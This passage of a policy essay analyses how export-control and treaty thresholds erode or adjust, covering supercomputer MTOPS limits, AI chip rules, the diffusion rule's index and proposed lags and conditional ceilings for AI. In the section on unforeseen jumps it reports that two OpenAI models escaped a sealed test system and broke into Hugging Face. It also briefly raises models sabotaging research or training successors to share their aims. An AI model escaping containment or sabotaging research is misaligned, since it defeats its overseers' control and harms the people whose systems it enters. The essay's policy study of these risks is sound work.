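In 1997 Congress set a second, lower threshold in law. Anyone selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country had to notify the government, which then had ten days to object. The president could raise that level, but the change took effect only six months after Congress received a written justification.

The first increase under this procedure, to 6,500 MTOPS, took effect on 1 February 2000. On the same day the Clinton administration announced the next one, to 12,500, which took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later the administration sent Congress notice of another increase. Congress then shortened the notice period to 60 days, and the increase that President Bush announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March.

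If computers double in power every year, they become 41% more powerful during a six-month wait and 12% more powerful during a 60-day wait. A new threshold with a comfortable margin could survive either wait, but the administration kept choosing thresholds close to the power of computers already on sale. By early 2002 a single Itanium chip matched the level above which exporters had to notify the government until August 2000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine could exceed the 1996 threshold for sensitive exports.

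Preparing a new threshold could take longer than the six-month statutory wait. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2009 to raise their computer threshold, and the president's report on the change went to Congress in February 2011, according to the official rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The same fourteen-month delay would matter far more in AI. If methods improve tenfold a year, a tenfold margin lasts twelve months, so a six-month wait would use up half that time and a fourteen-month delay would use up all of it.

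The law also required an official to visit every computer above the threshold after delivery. In January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to need export controls.

### Two bounds on a workable threshold

The 1996 increase rested largely on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argues that a workable threshold has a lower and an upper bound. Below the lower bound, computers are so common that tracking them would cost more than any government will spend. The upper bound is the performance that the users targeted by the control need for their military work, because a higher threshold would let them buy the computers they want.

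The lower bound depended on a machine's power, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many the makers sold, and whether they sold through resellers. The study treated a computer model as uncontrollable after two years on open sale, because by then the first customers were replacing their machines and the manufacturer might not know where the old ones went. By this reasoning, the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and would reach 7,000 by 1997. Many of the American security applications the team examined needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and others needed 10,000 or more.

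The two bounds were about to meet for the lower group of applications. A threshold of 7,000 could still protect the uses above 10,000, but if the lower bound kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 10,000 before the end of the decade. After that, no enforceable threshold would protect those applications.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) disputed both bounds. For the lower one, GAO found no empirical evidence that machines below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study it was criticizing had used vague criteria, saying that machines became hard to track at anywhere from 200 units to several thousand. GAO also applied a different test, whether a buyer could get such a machine from a foreign source without restrictions. By that test, computers above 2,000 MTOPS were still not readily available to third-tier countries, because American firms dominated the market and Japan and Germany had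 similar controls. The Commerce Department called this test a Cold War concept. The department considered whether machines were widespread anywhere, since a resold American computer is as useful to a weapons laboratory as a foreign one.

The upper bound was weaker because the study covered only what American users did with such machines. The government did not systematically collect data on anyone else. Officials then set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well inside the range their own study had found to be uncontrollable, and could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that figure.

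When the Department of Energy did look at other countries, in June 1998, it found that the useful level of computer performance depended on what data a country already had. The upper bound therefore differed from country to country and could fall quickly when a country gained new data. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear devices that May, and the results let them make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A country new to nuclear weapons could design simple ones on a personal computer.

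In AI, better methods lower the upper bound and cheaper chips raise the lower one. Suppose the gap between the two is a factor of 100. If only the lower bound moves, doubling each year, the gap closes in about six and a half years. If the upper bound also falls threefold a year, the gap closes in about two and a half years, and if it falls tenfold a year, in about eighteen months. A fixed compute limit set anywhere in the gap would fail sooner, when the first of the two bounds reached it.

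### Clusters and a new formula

MTOPS measured the performance of one machine, but a buyer could connect many machines and have them share a calculation. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already clustering weaker computers in this way. Owners of some computers could also add processors without the maker's help, so a machine could be below the threshold when it was exported and exceed it later. GAO suggested in 1998 that officials rate each computer at the highest performance it could reach, or require makers to modify exported machines so that nobody could upgrade them. When GAO asked government agencies for cases of countries secretly upgrading American machines past the threshold, they had none.

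Two years later GAO concluded that clustering had made the controls ineffective at keeping high-performance computing from countries of concern, and called MTOPS outdated and invalid. The formula left out how fast a machine fetches data from memory and how well its processors communicate, both of which affect its real speed. Two other expert reports in 2001 recommended dropping MTOPS, and one of them argued that no other measure would do any better. Supporters of MTOPS answered that everyone in the trade understood it and that a flawed benchmark was better than none.

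The Wassenaar members replaced it in December 2005, and the United States adopted the change in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) The new measure, adjusted peak performance, adds up over all of a computer's processors

APP = Σ (operations per clock cycle × clock speed × W),

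where the operations are additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A computer with 1,000 ordinary processors, each doing four operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles a second, has a peak of 12 trillion operations a second and a rating of 3.6 "weighted teraflops". With vector processors it would rate 10.8.

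The weights were meant to bring the rating closer to useful work, and they favoured computers built from ordinary parts. The formula still rated each machine as sold, so it did not account for a customer who bought ten and wired them together. In 2006 the Commerce Department said the controls achieved their purpose, but acknowledged that the spread of parts and know-how posed "significant challenges".

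### Chips built to fit under the line

On 7 October 2022 the bureau began to control exports of AI chips to China. Under its first test, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure that multiplied trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

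The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer needed to get under only one. Nvidia brought out the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a version of the much faster H100 with its links also slowed. Intel produced a scaled-down version of its Gaudi 2 chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* notes. The H800 was legal to sell even though it had more than three times the A100's score on the controlled measure of arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

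Navies did the same in the 1920s, building cruisers up to the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. A chip company can respond faster because it often needs only to switch off or slow down part of an existing chip. The A800 appeared within about a month of the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the test a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that officials had learned of chips below the 2022 threshold that were nearly as good for training AI models. The bureau dropped link speed as a condition and replaced its measure of arithmetic with "total processing performance" (TPP), partly because companies had complained that nobody had defined what counted as an operation. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

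The new rule added a density threshold because designers could get around a limit on TPP alone by replacing one powerful chip with a cluster of weaker ones. Suppose a designer replaces one chip with a TPP of 4,800 by three chips of 1,600, each on 250 square millimetres of silicon. A limit on TPP alone would let all three through, but each has a density of 6.4, and the new rule controlled any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A less dense chip could still avoid this control, but it would need more silicon for the same work and so cost more to make. Exporters also had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for chips in a second, lower band, which began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

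Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It missed the lower band by 32 points of TPP and about 0.3 of density. Nvidia stayed below the band by using a chip about as large as a factory can print in one piece to do less than half the arithmetic of the A100. The density rule was meant to force roughly this waste on designers.

But Nvidia had given the H20 very fast memory, which no threshold yet covered. When a model answers users, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* found the H20 about 20% faster at this work than the banned H100, although the H100 has over six times the TPP. In 2022 the bureau was thinking mainly of training, but by the time the H20 was on sale, reasoning models had made the compute used for answering much more important. In April 2025 the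 government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but it relented in July.

### The changes of 2026

The next revision allowed more powerful chips to be considered for a licence. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed applications to sell chips to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Previously, they presumed that they would refuse. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's published specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so these limits, like the 190,000 MTOPS limit of 2002, seem to have been set to fit a particular product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A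 Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H20 as previously the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally buy, and the H200 as about six times as powerful.

The rule also caps the number of a given chip that a company may ship to China at half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment.

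A customer can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time on one in another country. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that its licence requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports. A threshold for renting has been in force since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to supply chips to any data centre that it knows will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres linked to work as one are counted together. The rule also removes most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had declined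 to enforce since May 2025. That scheme included a threshold for AI models, which was tied to the best open models.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At a third of their full speed, they would take about fifteen months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for training compute. The new limit therefore keeps a single tenant well short of a frontier training run, but allows a good deal of fine-tuning and serving a model to many users. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run thousands of AI agents, which don't need to exchange data quickly with each other.

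| Date | Yardstick | Line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and link speed | 4,800 and 600 GB/s |
| October 2023 | TPP, or TPP with density | 4,800, or 1,600 with density 5.92 |
| January 2026 (case-by-case review) | TPP and memory bandwidth | Below 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s |
| November 2026 | Total TPP available to Chinese-owned companies | 12 million per data centre or linked group |

For supercomputers, officials kept one measure for over a decade and raised the threshold almost a thousandfold. For chips, they have kept 4,800 as the main licensing threshold for four years, while the bureau has repeatedly added other quantities to measure. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed to a change of policy behind this difference. The older "sliding scale" approach aimed to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead, so the threshold rose as the market advanced. In 2022 the national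 security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned that approach in favour of as large a lead as possible, so officials no longer had reason to raise the threshold just because chips had improved.

The rule became more complicated even though the number stayed fixed. The bureau introduced each new measure in response to a product or practice that took advantage of something the previous one left out, first slow links, then fast memory, then rented chips. It could make these changes quickly because it acted alone. It is exempt from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect, and the January 2026 rule applied from the day it was published. Adding memory bandwidth to a treaty between two rival states would require both to agree, and the state with better memory would have a reason to refuse.

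### Whether an eroding line buys time

Defenders of export thresholds can accept all this and still argue that a threshold may be worth having even if it eventually fails. GAO's evidence from 1998 supports that view. Computers above 2,000 MTOPS were spreading, but officials believed that the machines China and India built themselves ran at only about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. They thought Russia had never built one faster than 2,000 MTOPS and was three to ten years behind the West. These countries could still try to smuggle, cluster or upgrade computers, but each option took effort and money. A density rule also imposes a cost, because the buyer has to pay for more silicon.

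How long a performance threshold can delay a buyer depends on what the computer is for. Desktop computers did not reach 7,000 MTOPS, the civilian threshold in force from January 1996, until 2004. If officials had left that threshold unchanged, it could have delayed ordinary civilian buyers for some years when their work needed a single machine of that power. It did not delay work on a first, simple nuclear weapon, since a personal computer was enough. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, machines useful to them were below the threshold.

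This is why GAO kept asking the government to find out which uses mattered and how much performance each one needed. Johnson, a GAO official, made the same complaint to the Senate in May 2000, a few months after the fourth revision since 1993. Officials had raised the thresholds whenever the market caught up, without estimating what they were giving up each time (Johnson 2000). A two-year delay may be ample if defenders need eighteen months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and worthless if they need five years, but the government could not have said which case it was in.

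An export threshold slows one side while the other keeps improving, so it can succeed by preserving a gap even when both sides become more dangerous. A ceiling shared by rivals has to delay the dangerous capability for everyone. Chips just under an export threshold leave the buyer some years behind the seller, whereas a model just under a shared ceiling may be as dangerous as the one the parties meant to forbid.

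## Limits that move by a rule fixed in advance

American officials raised the supercomputer threshold by hand, usually after the market had reached it, and Congress added a waiting period to every change. A self-adjusting limit avoids that delay because the parties negotiate a formula once and the limit then moves without another negotiation. The escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty came close, since an outsider's oversized battleship freed the parties from the old limit, but they still had to agree on the new number. There are four kinds of formula:

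- A calendar limit changes on dates written into the agreement.
- An indexed limit follows some other quantity, such as the largest training run to date or the capability of the best model that anyone can download.
- A deployment lag allows only models at least a set number of months old to be used for a stated purpose.
- A conditional limit rises when a stated safeguard exists.

### Up or down

Whoever writes the formula has to decide in advance whether the limit should rise or fall. In the pathogen example, better methods cut the compute needed for the dangerous skill to a third each year, so a compute ceiling has to fall at the same rate to keep the same margin. But a limit may need to rise because defenders repair software flaws and cheaper chips bring harmless projects up to the ceiling.

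The danger from a given amount of training compute can fall in one field and rise in another in the same year. A model trained on 10^26 FLOP may be less of a threat to computer networks than when the agreement was signed, because the networks have been repaired, and more of a threat in biology, because better methods have made it more capable. A single compute ceiling covers both skills, so any change that suits one is wrong for the other. Parties who want the limit to follow the danger would need a separate limit for each skill, and would have to measure the skills directly.

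### A calendar for chips

One of the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's diffusion rule of January 2025 rose on a fixed schedule. It applied to data-centre operators from outside a list of close American allies. Once an operator had passed a security review, it could install up to a set amount of computing power in each country, measured in total processing performance (TPP), as in the chip controls. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists the amounts. The limit began at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, rose by about 317 million a quarter for a year and then by about 791 million a quarter, and ended at 5,064 million in 2027. That is roughly 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips at the start and 320,000 at the end.

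The allowance therefore grew eightfold in two years. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years, so an operator that started level with the frontier and used its full allowance would have ended with about a third of the computing power it needed to keep up. A limit that rises on a fixed schedule can slow an operator in this way without ever stopping its growth, provided the drafters correctly guessed how fast everyone else would grow.

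The bureau set a separate total of 790 million TPP for each country for 2025 to 2027. It gave no figures for later years because security needs and the AI industry were changing, and planned to review the totals annually instead.

### The index in the diffusion rule

The index applied to model weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training and that a thief would need to run the model. Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Officials would presume approval for companies based in 18 allied countries and refusal for almost everyone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 10^26 because smaller models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved little.

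Two notes to the rule made the threshold move. The first exempted all published weights. It also exempted models made by training a published model further, unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the number defined in the second note.

The second note defined that number. Take the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Then work out how many operations a developer would need to train a model equally capable using the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt, and the number could not fall when methods improved. If N(s) is the number of operations calculated at time s, the threshold at time t was

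T(t) = max(10^26, largest N(s) for any s up to t).

Suppose matching the best published model would take 4 × 10^26 operations. The threshold rises to 4 × 10^26, and closed models below it need no licence. A year later, better methods have cut the operations needed for the same model to about 1.3 × 10^26, but the threshold stays at 4 × 10^26 to give exporters certainty. If nobody has published a better model, a company can now use the new methods and just under 4 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model with about three times the effective compute of the best published one, and export it without a licence.

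The rule also covered distillation, which compute thresholds usually miss. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Distilling from a closed model therefore added much more to the compute count than distilling from an open one.

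The bureau argued for the index on the grounds that nobody has a reason to steal a closed model that is weaker than one they can download. That is a good argument for an export control, which is meant to keep a lead, but it doesn't help much when frontier models need less compute each year, because the threshold could only rise. In January 2025 no open model was known to have passed 10^26. A year later Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10^24, so a model of that kind would have left the threshold at 10^26. Meanwhile, closed models were falling below the threshold, and the rule would not have covered the weights of most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

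No company ever had to apply the index. According to GAO, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies were to comply from 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In the announcement, the administration objected to burdens on American companies and to the treatment of dozens of countries as second-tier partners, but did not mention the index.

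Withdrawing the text took much longer. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a replacement for parts of the rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided in 2026 that the planned withdrawal of the rule was not yet a final action, so the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), reported the same in the middle of the year. So for more than a year the United States had a self-adjusting threshold in its regulations that nobody maintained or obeyed. A formula can spare the parties a renegotiation, but it works only as long as the government is willing to apply it.

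### When the open model is the dangerous one

The diffusion rule indexed its threshold to the capability of the best open model, regardless of whether that model was dangerous. If someone had published a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the threshold would have risen to exempt every closed model of the same ability. This is defensible for an export control, because anyone could already download a model capable of the same harm. The bureau also judged that the benefits of open models "currently" outweighed the risks, and said the government would keep watching them.

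The same index would be much harder to defend as a ceiling between rival states. Once a dangerous open model was released, the index would allow both states to build models as dangerous or somewhat worse. The argument that a closed model matching an open one adds no harm works for an amateur with a laptop. It is weaker for a state that can run thousands of copies with more compute per answer, and it doesn't apply to models that misbehave on their own, because each additional developer adds to the risk. Drafters could exclude from the index any open model that tests show has dangerous skills. The index would then not rise when such a model was released, but someone would have to run the tests, so it would no longer adjust by itself.

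American policy on testing has not settled the matter either. In August 2026 the White House prepared a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covered only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". That wording ties the framework's scope to the frontier. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

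An index also changes developers' incentives. Suppose the parties agree to cap every new model at k times the effective compute of the best open model, and open developers take four months to match the best closed model. If a closed developer builds up to the cap, an open model matches it four months later and the cap rises by a factor of k. The frontier can grow by a factor of k every four months, or k³ a year, which is 8 when k is 2 and 125 when k is 5. The index slows progress only if k is smaller than the factor by which the frontier would have grown in those four months without it.

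A developer that finds four months too long can shorten the wait by publishing its own model, which entitles it to build one k times better. It gives up a product, but a state that wanted to get past the ceiling might consider that a small loss. Developers outside the agreement can also raise the ceiling.

Indexing to the frontier itself has a similar flaw. If the ceiling is some multiple of the best model, the leading developer raises the ceiling for everyone by reaching it. Such an index does less harm as a trigger for reporting. Kumar and Manning's threshold, a tenth of the largest training run, would keep capturing 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the leader doubles the size of its run, the threshold also doubles, and some smaller competitors no longer have to report.

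### Nine months behind

AI companies commonly use a new model for their own research before they sell it, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. The newsletter Noahpinion describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models sped up the training of a model significantly more than people did when given the same time. A company that has the best model can therefore use it to build the next one sooner.

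In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose breaking that link with a lag. Companies would use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, and their best guess for the lag is nine months. They want to lengthen the period in which AI comes to surpass people, and to delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. They offer the lag as one option for American regulation and expect it to be promising for an international agreement too. The cooling-off period that Jared Kaplan supports at Anthropic is a shorter lag of the same kind.

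Under the proposal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would become available for AI research by March 2027. At the rate of progress Epoch AI measures, a nine-month-old model is about 12 points behind the frontier on Epoch's capability index.

A lag depends only on a date, not on a test score or compute figure, so it never becomes outdated in the way other limits do. If A(t) is the capability of the best model in existence at time t and L is the lag, researchers may use models with capability up to A(t − L). With a nine-month lag, researchers reach each capability level nine months after the frontier does, and doubling the lag to eighteen months delays them by only another nine. To keep the permitted capability constant, the lag would have to grow by a month every month.

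For AI research the lag also affects the curve itself, because older models do slower research. An extreme case shows how much. Suppose AI does all the research on methods, and methods improve at a rate proportional to how advanced the methods behind the working models are:

dA/dt = r · A(t − L).

Here A stands for the gain from better methods, and its growth settles at a steady rate λ that satisfies λe^(λL) = r. If methods would improve threefold a year without a lag, r is 1.10, and a nine-month lag reduces the improvement to about 1.9× a year. If they would improve tenfold, the lag reduces it to about 2.9×. The lag slows fast progress more than slow progress, which is attractive to anyone worried about runaway progress. But λ is positive for any r and L, so progress continues without a ceiling. People and their computers still do much of the work today, so the real effect would be somewhere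 between this and a plain nine-month delay.

A reader of the AI Futures Project post raised two objections. The first is that companies would build up capability internally without feedback from real use about whether the newer models behave well. How far this applies depends partly on what the lag covers. A lag on AI research alone would still let companies sell a new model at once, but the objection applies fully to a broader lag.

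The second objection, which I find harder to answer, is that nobody can say exactly when training ends.

A company can keep adjusting a model for as long as it sells it. If every adjustment restarts the nine-month wait, the company can't fix a fault in an old model without losing the use of it for that time. If adjustments don't restart the wait, the company can declare training finished early and keep improving the model while it waits. Drafters could allow a small amount of extra training, as the diffusion rule did for open models, but a small amount of reinforcement learning can make a model considerably more capable.

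A lag also creates an overhang, because at any moment the companies hold nine months of better models that they are not allowed to use for research. If the agreement collapses, they can start using the newest one the same day.

### Raising the limit when a safeguard exists

Under the diffusion rule, the United States could double a country's allocation, from 790 million to 1,580 million TPP, if its government gave satisfactory assurances that it would protect American chips. The United States decided whether the assurances were good enough. Rival states setting limits this way would need a judge whom both accepted.

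Pachocki's proposed perplexity limits are also conditional, since developers would cross them only after a milestone in monitoring. The most ambitious option from Lifland and colleagues is conditional as well. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum. A company with strong evidence of safety could then build more capable models, and companies would have reason to agree on methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. Lifland and colleagues call a well-run version ideal, but warn that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it.

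One example of a maximum is an existential risk below 1% a month. A company that used the whole allowance for three years would create a total risk of 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. Even a monthly limit that sounds strict therefore needs to fall quickly or apply for only a short time.

### One example under four rules

The pathogen example lets us compare all four rules over three years. At signing, training the dangerous model takes 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and methods improve threefold a year. Suppose the largest training run at signing is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, developers would make it five times larger each year if they could, and open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Without a limit, effective compute at the frontier then grows fifteenfold a year.

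The table shows the effective compute of the strongest model in use under each rule, on a scale where 1 is the dangerous level. The lag in this example applies to every use outside the laboratory, because a lag on research alone would not keep the pathogen model from the public. The conditional ceiling rises from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP when a safeguard against misuse is ready, which in this example takes eighteen months.

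| Rule | Signing | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Dangerous model in use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.13 | 1.9 | 28 | 420 | 9 months |
| Fixed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP | 0.13 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 15 months |
| Calendar: 10^27 FLOP, falling to a third each year | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Never |
| Index: twice the best open model | 0.13 | 1.0 | 8 | 64 | 12 months |
| Lag of nine months | 0.02 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 55 | 18 months |
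| Condition: 10^27 FLOP, then 10^28 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 23 | 68 | 15 months |

The calendar does best because its drafters guessed exactly how fast methods would improve. It doesn't constrain developers for the first three months, but after that it becomes more restrictive every year. By the third year it allows 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1/1,700 of what the largest developers would like to use, and it stops many smaller companies too. If methods improve tenfold a year, the calendar falls too slowly, and the dangerous model fits under it after about fourteen months. If they only double each year, then by the third year the calendar forbids everything above 7% of the dangerous level. A ceiling that doubled each year to spare industry would delay the dangerous model by only about two days compared with no limit.

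The index binds from the start, because the best closed model at signing is about two and a half times as far along as the best open one. Developers would presumably keep the models they have, as Britain kept the *Hood*. Even so, the index gains only three months. If the parties had set it at five times the best open model, it would have started at almost exactly 10^27 and would not have constrained developers at any point in the three years.

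The lag gives nine months of delay, more than the fixed ceiling does, and it constantly restricts every developer who wants to use a newer model. It applies equally to a harmless translation model and a pathogen guide, so it is too strict for most of what it covers. It also prevents nothing permanently, and by the third year the public has models 55 times past the dangerous level.

The conditional ceiling stays fixed until the safeguard is ready. In the example, the safeguard comes three months too late, because the condition only controls when the ceiling rises and nothing lowers it in the meantime. The rule would have worked if the safeguard had taken a year. A conditional ceiling therefore also needs a schedule that lowers it until the condition is met. With both, the strongest model would stay at a quarter of the dangerous level until the safeguard existed, and developers would have a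 strong reason to finish the safeguard.

### A jump that no schedule foresaw

All these figures assume smooth growth, but six months after signing somebody could find a technique that makes a model perform as well as one trained with ten times the compute, as reasoning models did on some tests.

Under the fixed ceiling, developers can immediately train a model more than four times past the dangerous level. Under the calendar ceiling, they can train a model two and a half times past it, and that gap never closes because the ceiling keeps falling only fast enough to offset ordinary progress. The conditional ceiling fails at the same moment as the fixed one. Limiting measured capability instead would help if the tests could be trusted, because a sudden jump in efficiency would then let developers reach the limit sooner without raising the capability it allows.

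With the index, the result depends on who makes the discovery. If a closed developer makes it and keeps it secret, the best open model doesn't change, and the ceiling holds until open developers catch up. If an open developer publishes a model built with the technique, that model is past the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.8, and the index lets closed developers go to twice that model's level the same day.

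A jump can come from faster research overall as well as from a single invention. CSET's workshop concluded that increasingly automated AI research could cause major strategic surprise, though its experts disagreed about how likely that is. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* considers a company that currently halves its training compute requirements each year. If AI made its software progress three times faster, better methods alone would increase effective compute eightfold in a year. A calendar written for the old rate would only halve the ceiling that year, leaving it four times too high by the end. That would use up the whole margin in the pathogen example.

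The lag is the only one of the four rules that gives the same amount of warning however large the jump is. The technique that appears in month six reaches the public in month fifteen, and in the meantime the company and any inspectors can study what it does. But the model already exists during those months, and someone may steal it or it may escape. In late July 2026, Mitchell reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its strongest models had escaped a sealed test system and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A lag on use would not have stopped them, because they were still in testing.

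Nine months of warning is also of little use if the rule still allows the model's release on schedule. Someone would need the authority to lengthen the wait for that model, and would have to use it before month fifteen.

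## Limits that a treaty body or regulator can change

The parties can agree on an initial limit and give a treaty body or regulator the power to change it, instead of writing a formula. States usually change a treaty by amending it, but an amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it, so the limit can differ between countries for years. The body or regulator can change the limit for everyone at once. How well this works depends on who may propose a change, who decides, whether a state that disagrees still has to comply, and how long the process takes.

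### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of certain chemicals each country may produce and consume, mostly as a percentage of the country's own figure for a baseline year. Article 2 lets the parties "adjust" these percentages and their dates. The secretariat sends a proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new schedule binds every party without ratification by national parliaments, including any party that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

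The parties used this power to tighten the schedule for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1987 the industrialised countries agreed to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol takes more than a year from proposal to effect. The first adjustments took effect in March 1991, eight months after the parties adopted them, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In March 2007, according to the EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*, the United States proposed ending the use of HCFCs, a milder replacement for CFCs, ten years early. Five other governments or groups of governments also made proposals, and *Recent International Developments in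 Saving the Ozone Layer* reports that 191 countries agreed on a faster schedule that September. The industry body EFCTC expected it to take effect before June 2008. On that timeline, the process would take just under fifteen months, including twelve for the two notice periods.

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments made at seven meetings, five in the 1990s and the others in 2007 and 2018.

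The parties can use this procedure only for chemicals that the protocol already lists. Manufacturers later replaced HCFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do trap heat. Adding HFCs required an ordinary amendment, which the parties agreed on at Kigali in October 2016 and the United States ratified six years later. An AI treaty with the same rules could lower a compute ceiling by adjustment, but it would need an amendment to limit something new, such as memory bandwidth or the compute a model uses to answer. Judging by the American chip controls, an AI treaty would probably need to add new kinds of limits more often than adjust existing ones.

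### Nerve agents that were not on the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers new weapons because it defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A new nerve agent is therefore banned as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon.

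The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. The lists didn't include the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. When somebody used one in England in 2018 to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, the attack broke the convention even though the agent wasn't listed. But no country had been obliged to declare its Novichok stocks or open them to routine inspection. According to Costanzi Research, listing a chemical adds those duties, which are strictest for Schedule 1.

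Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can propose a change to its lists of chemicals. If the executive council recommends the proposal and nobody objects, it passes without a vote; otherwise all the parties decide at their annual conference. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision of the OPCW, which runs the convention. Russia objected, but agreed once the other states had accepted its own proposal to list other kinds of chemicals too, as the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* recounts. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. These first changes to the lists took effect on 7 June 2020, almost twenty months after the first proposal was submitted.

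Under the convention, such changes apply to all parties after 180 days, without ratification. But these amendments came into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the general date, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021). Canada had co-sponsored one of the two proposals, so reluctance probably doesn't explain the delay.

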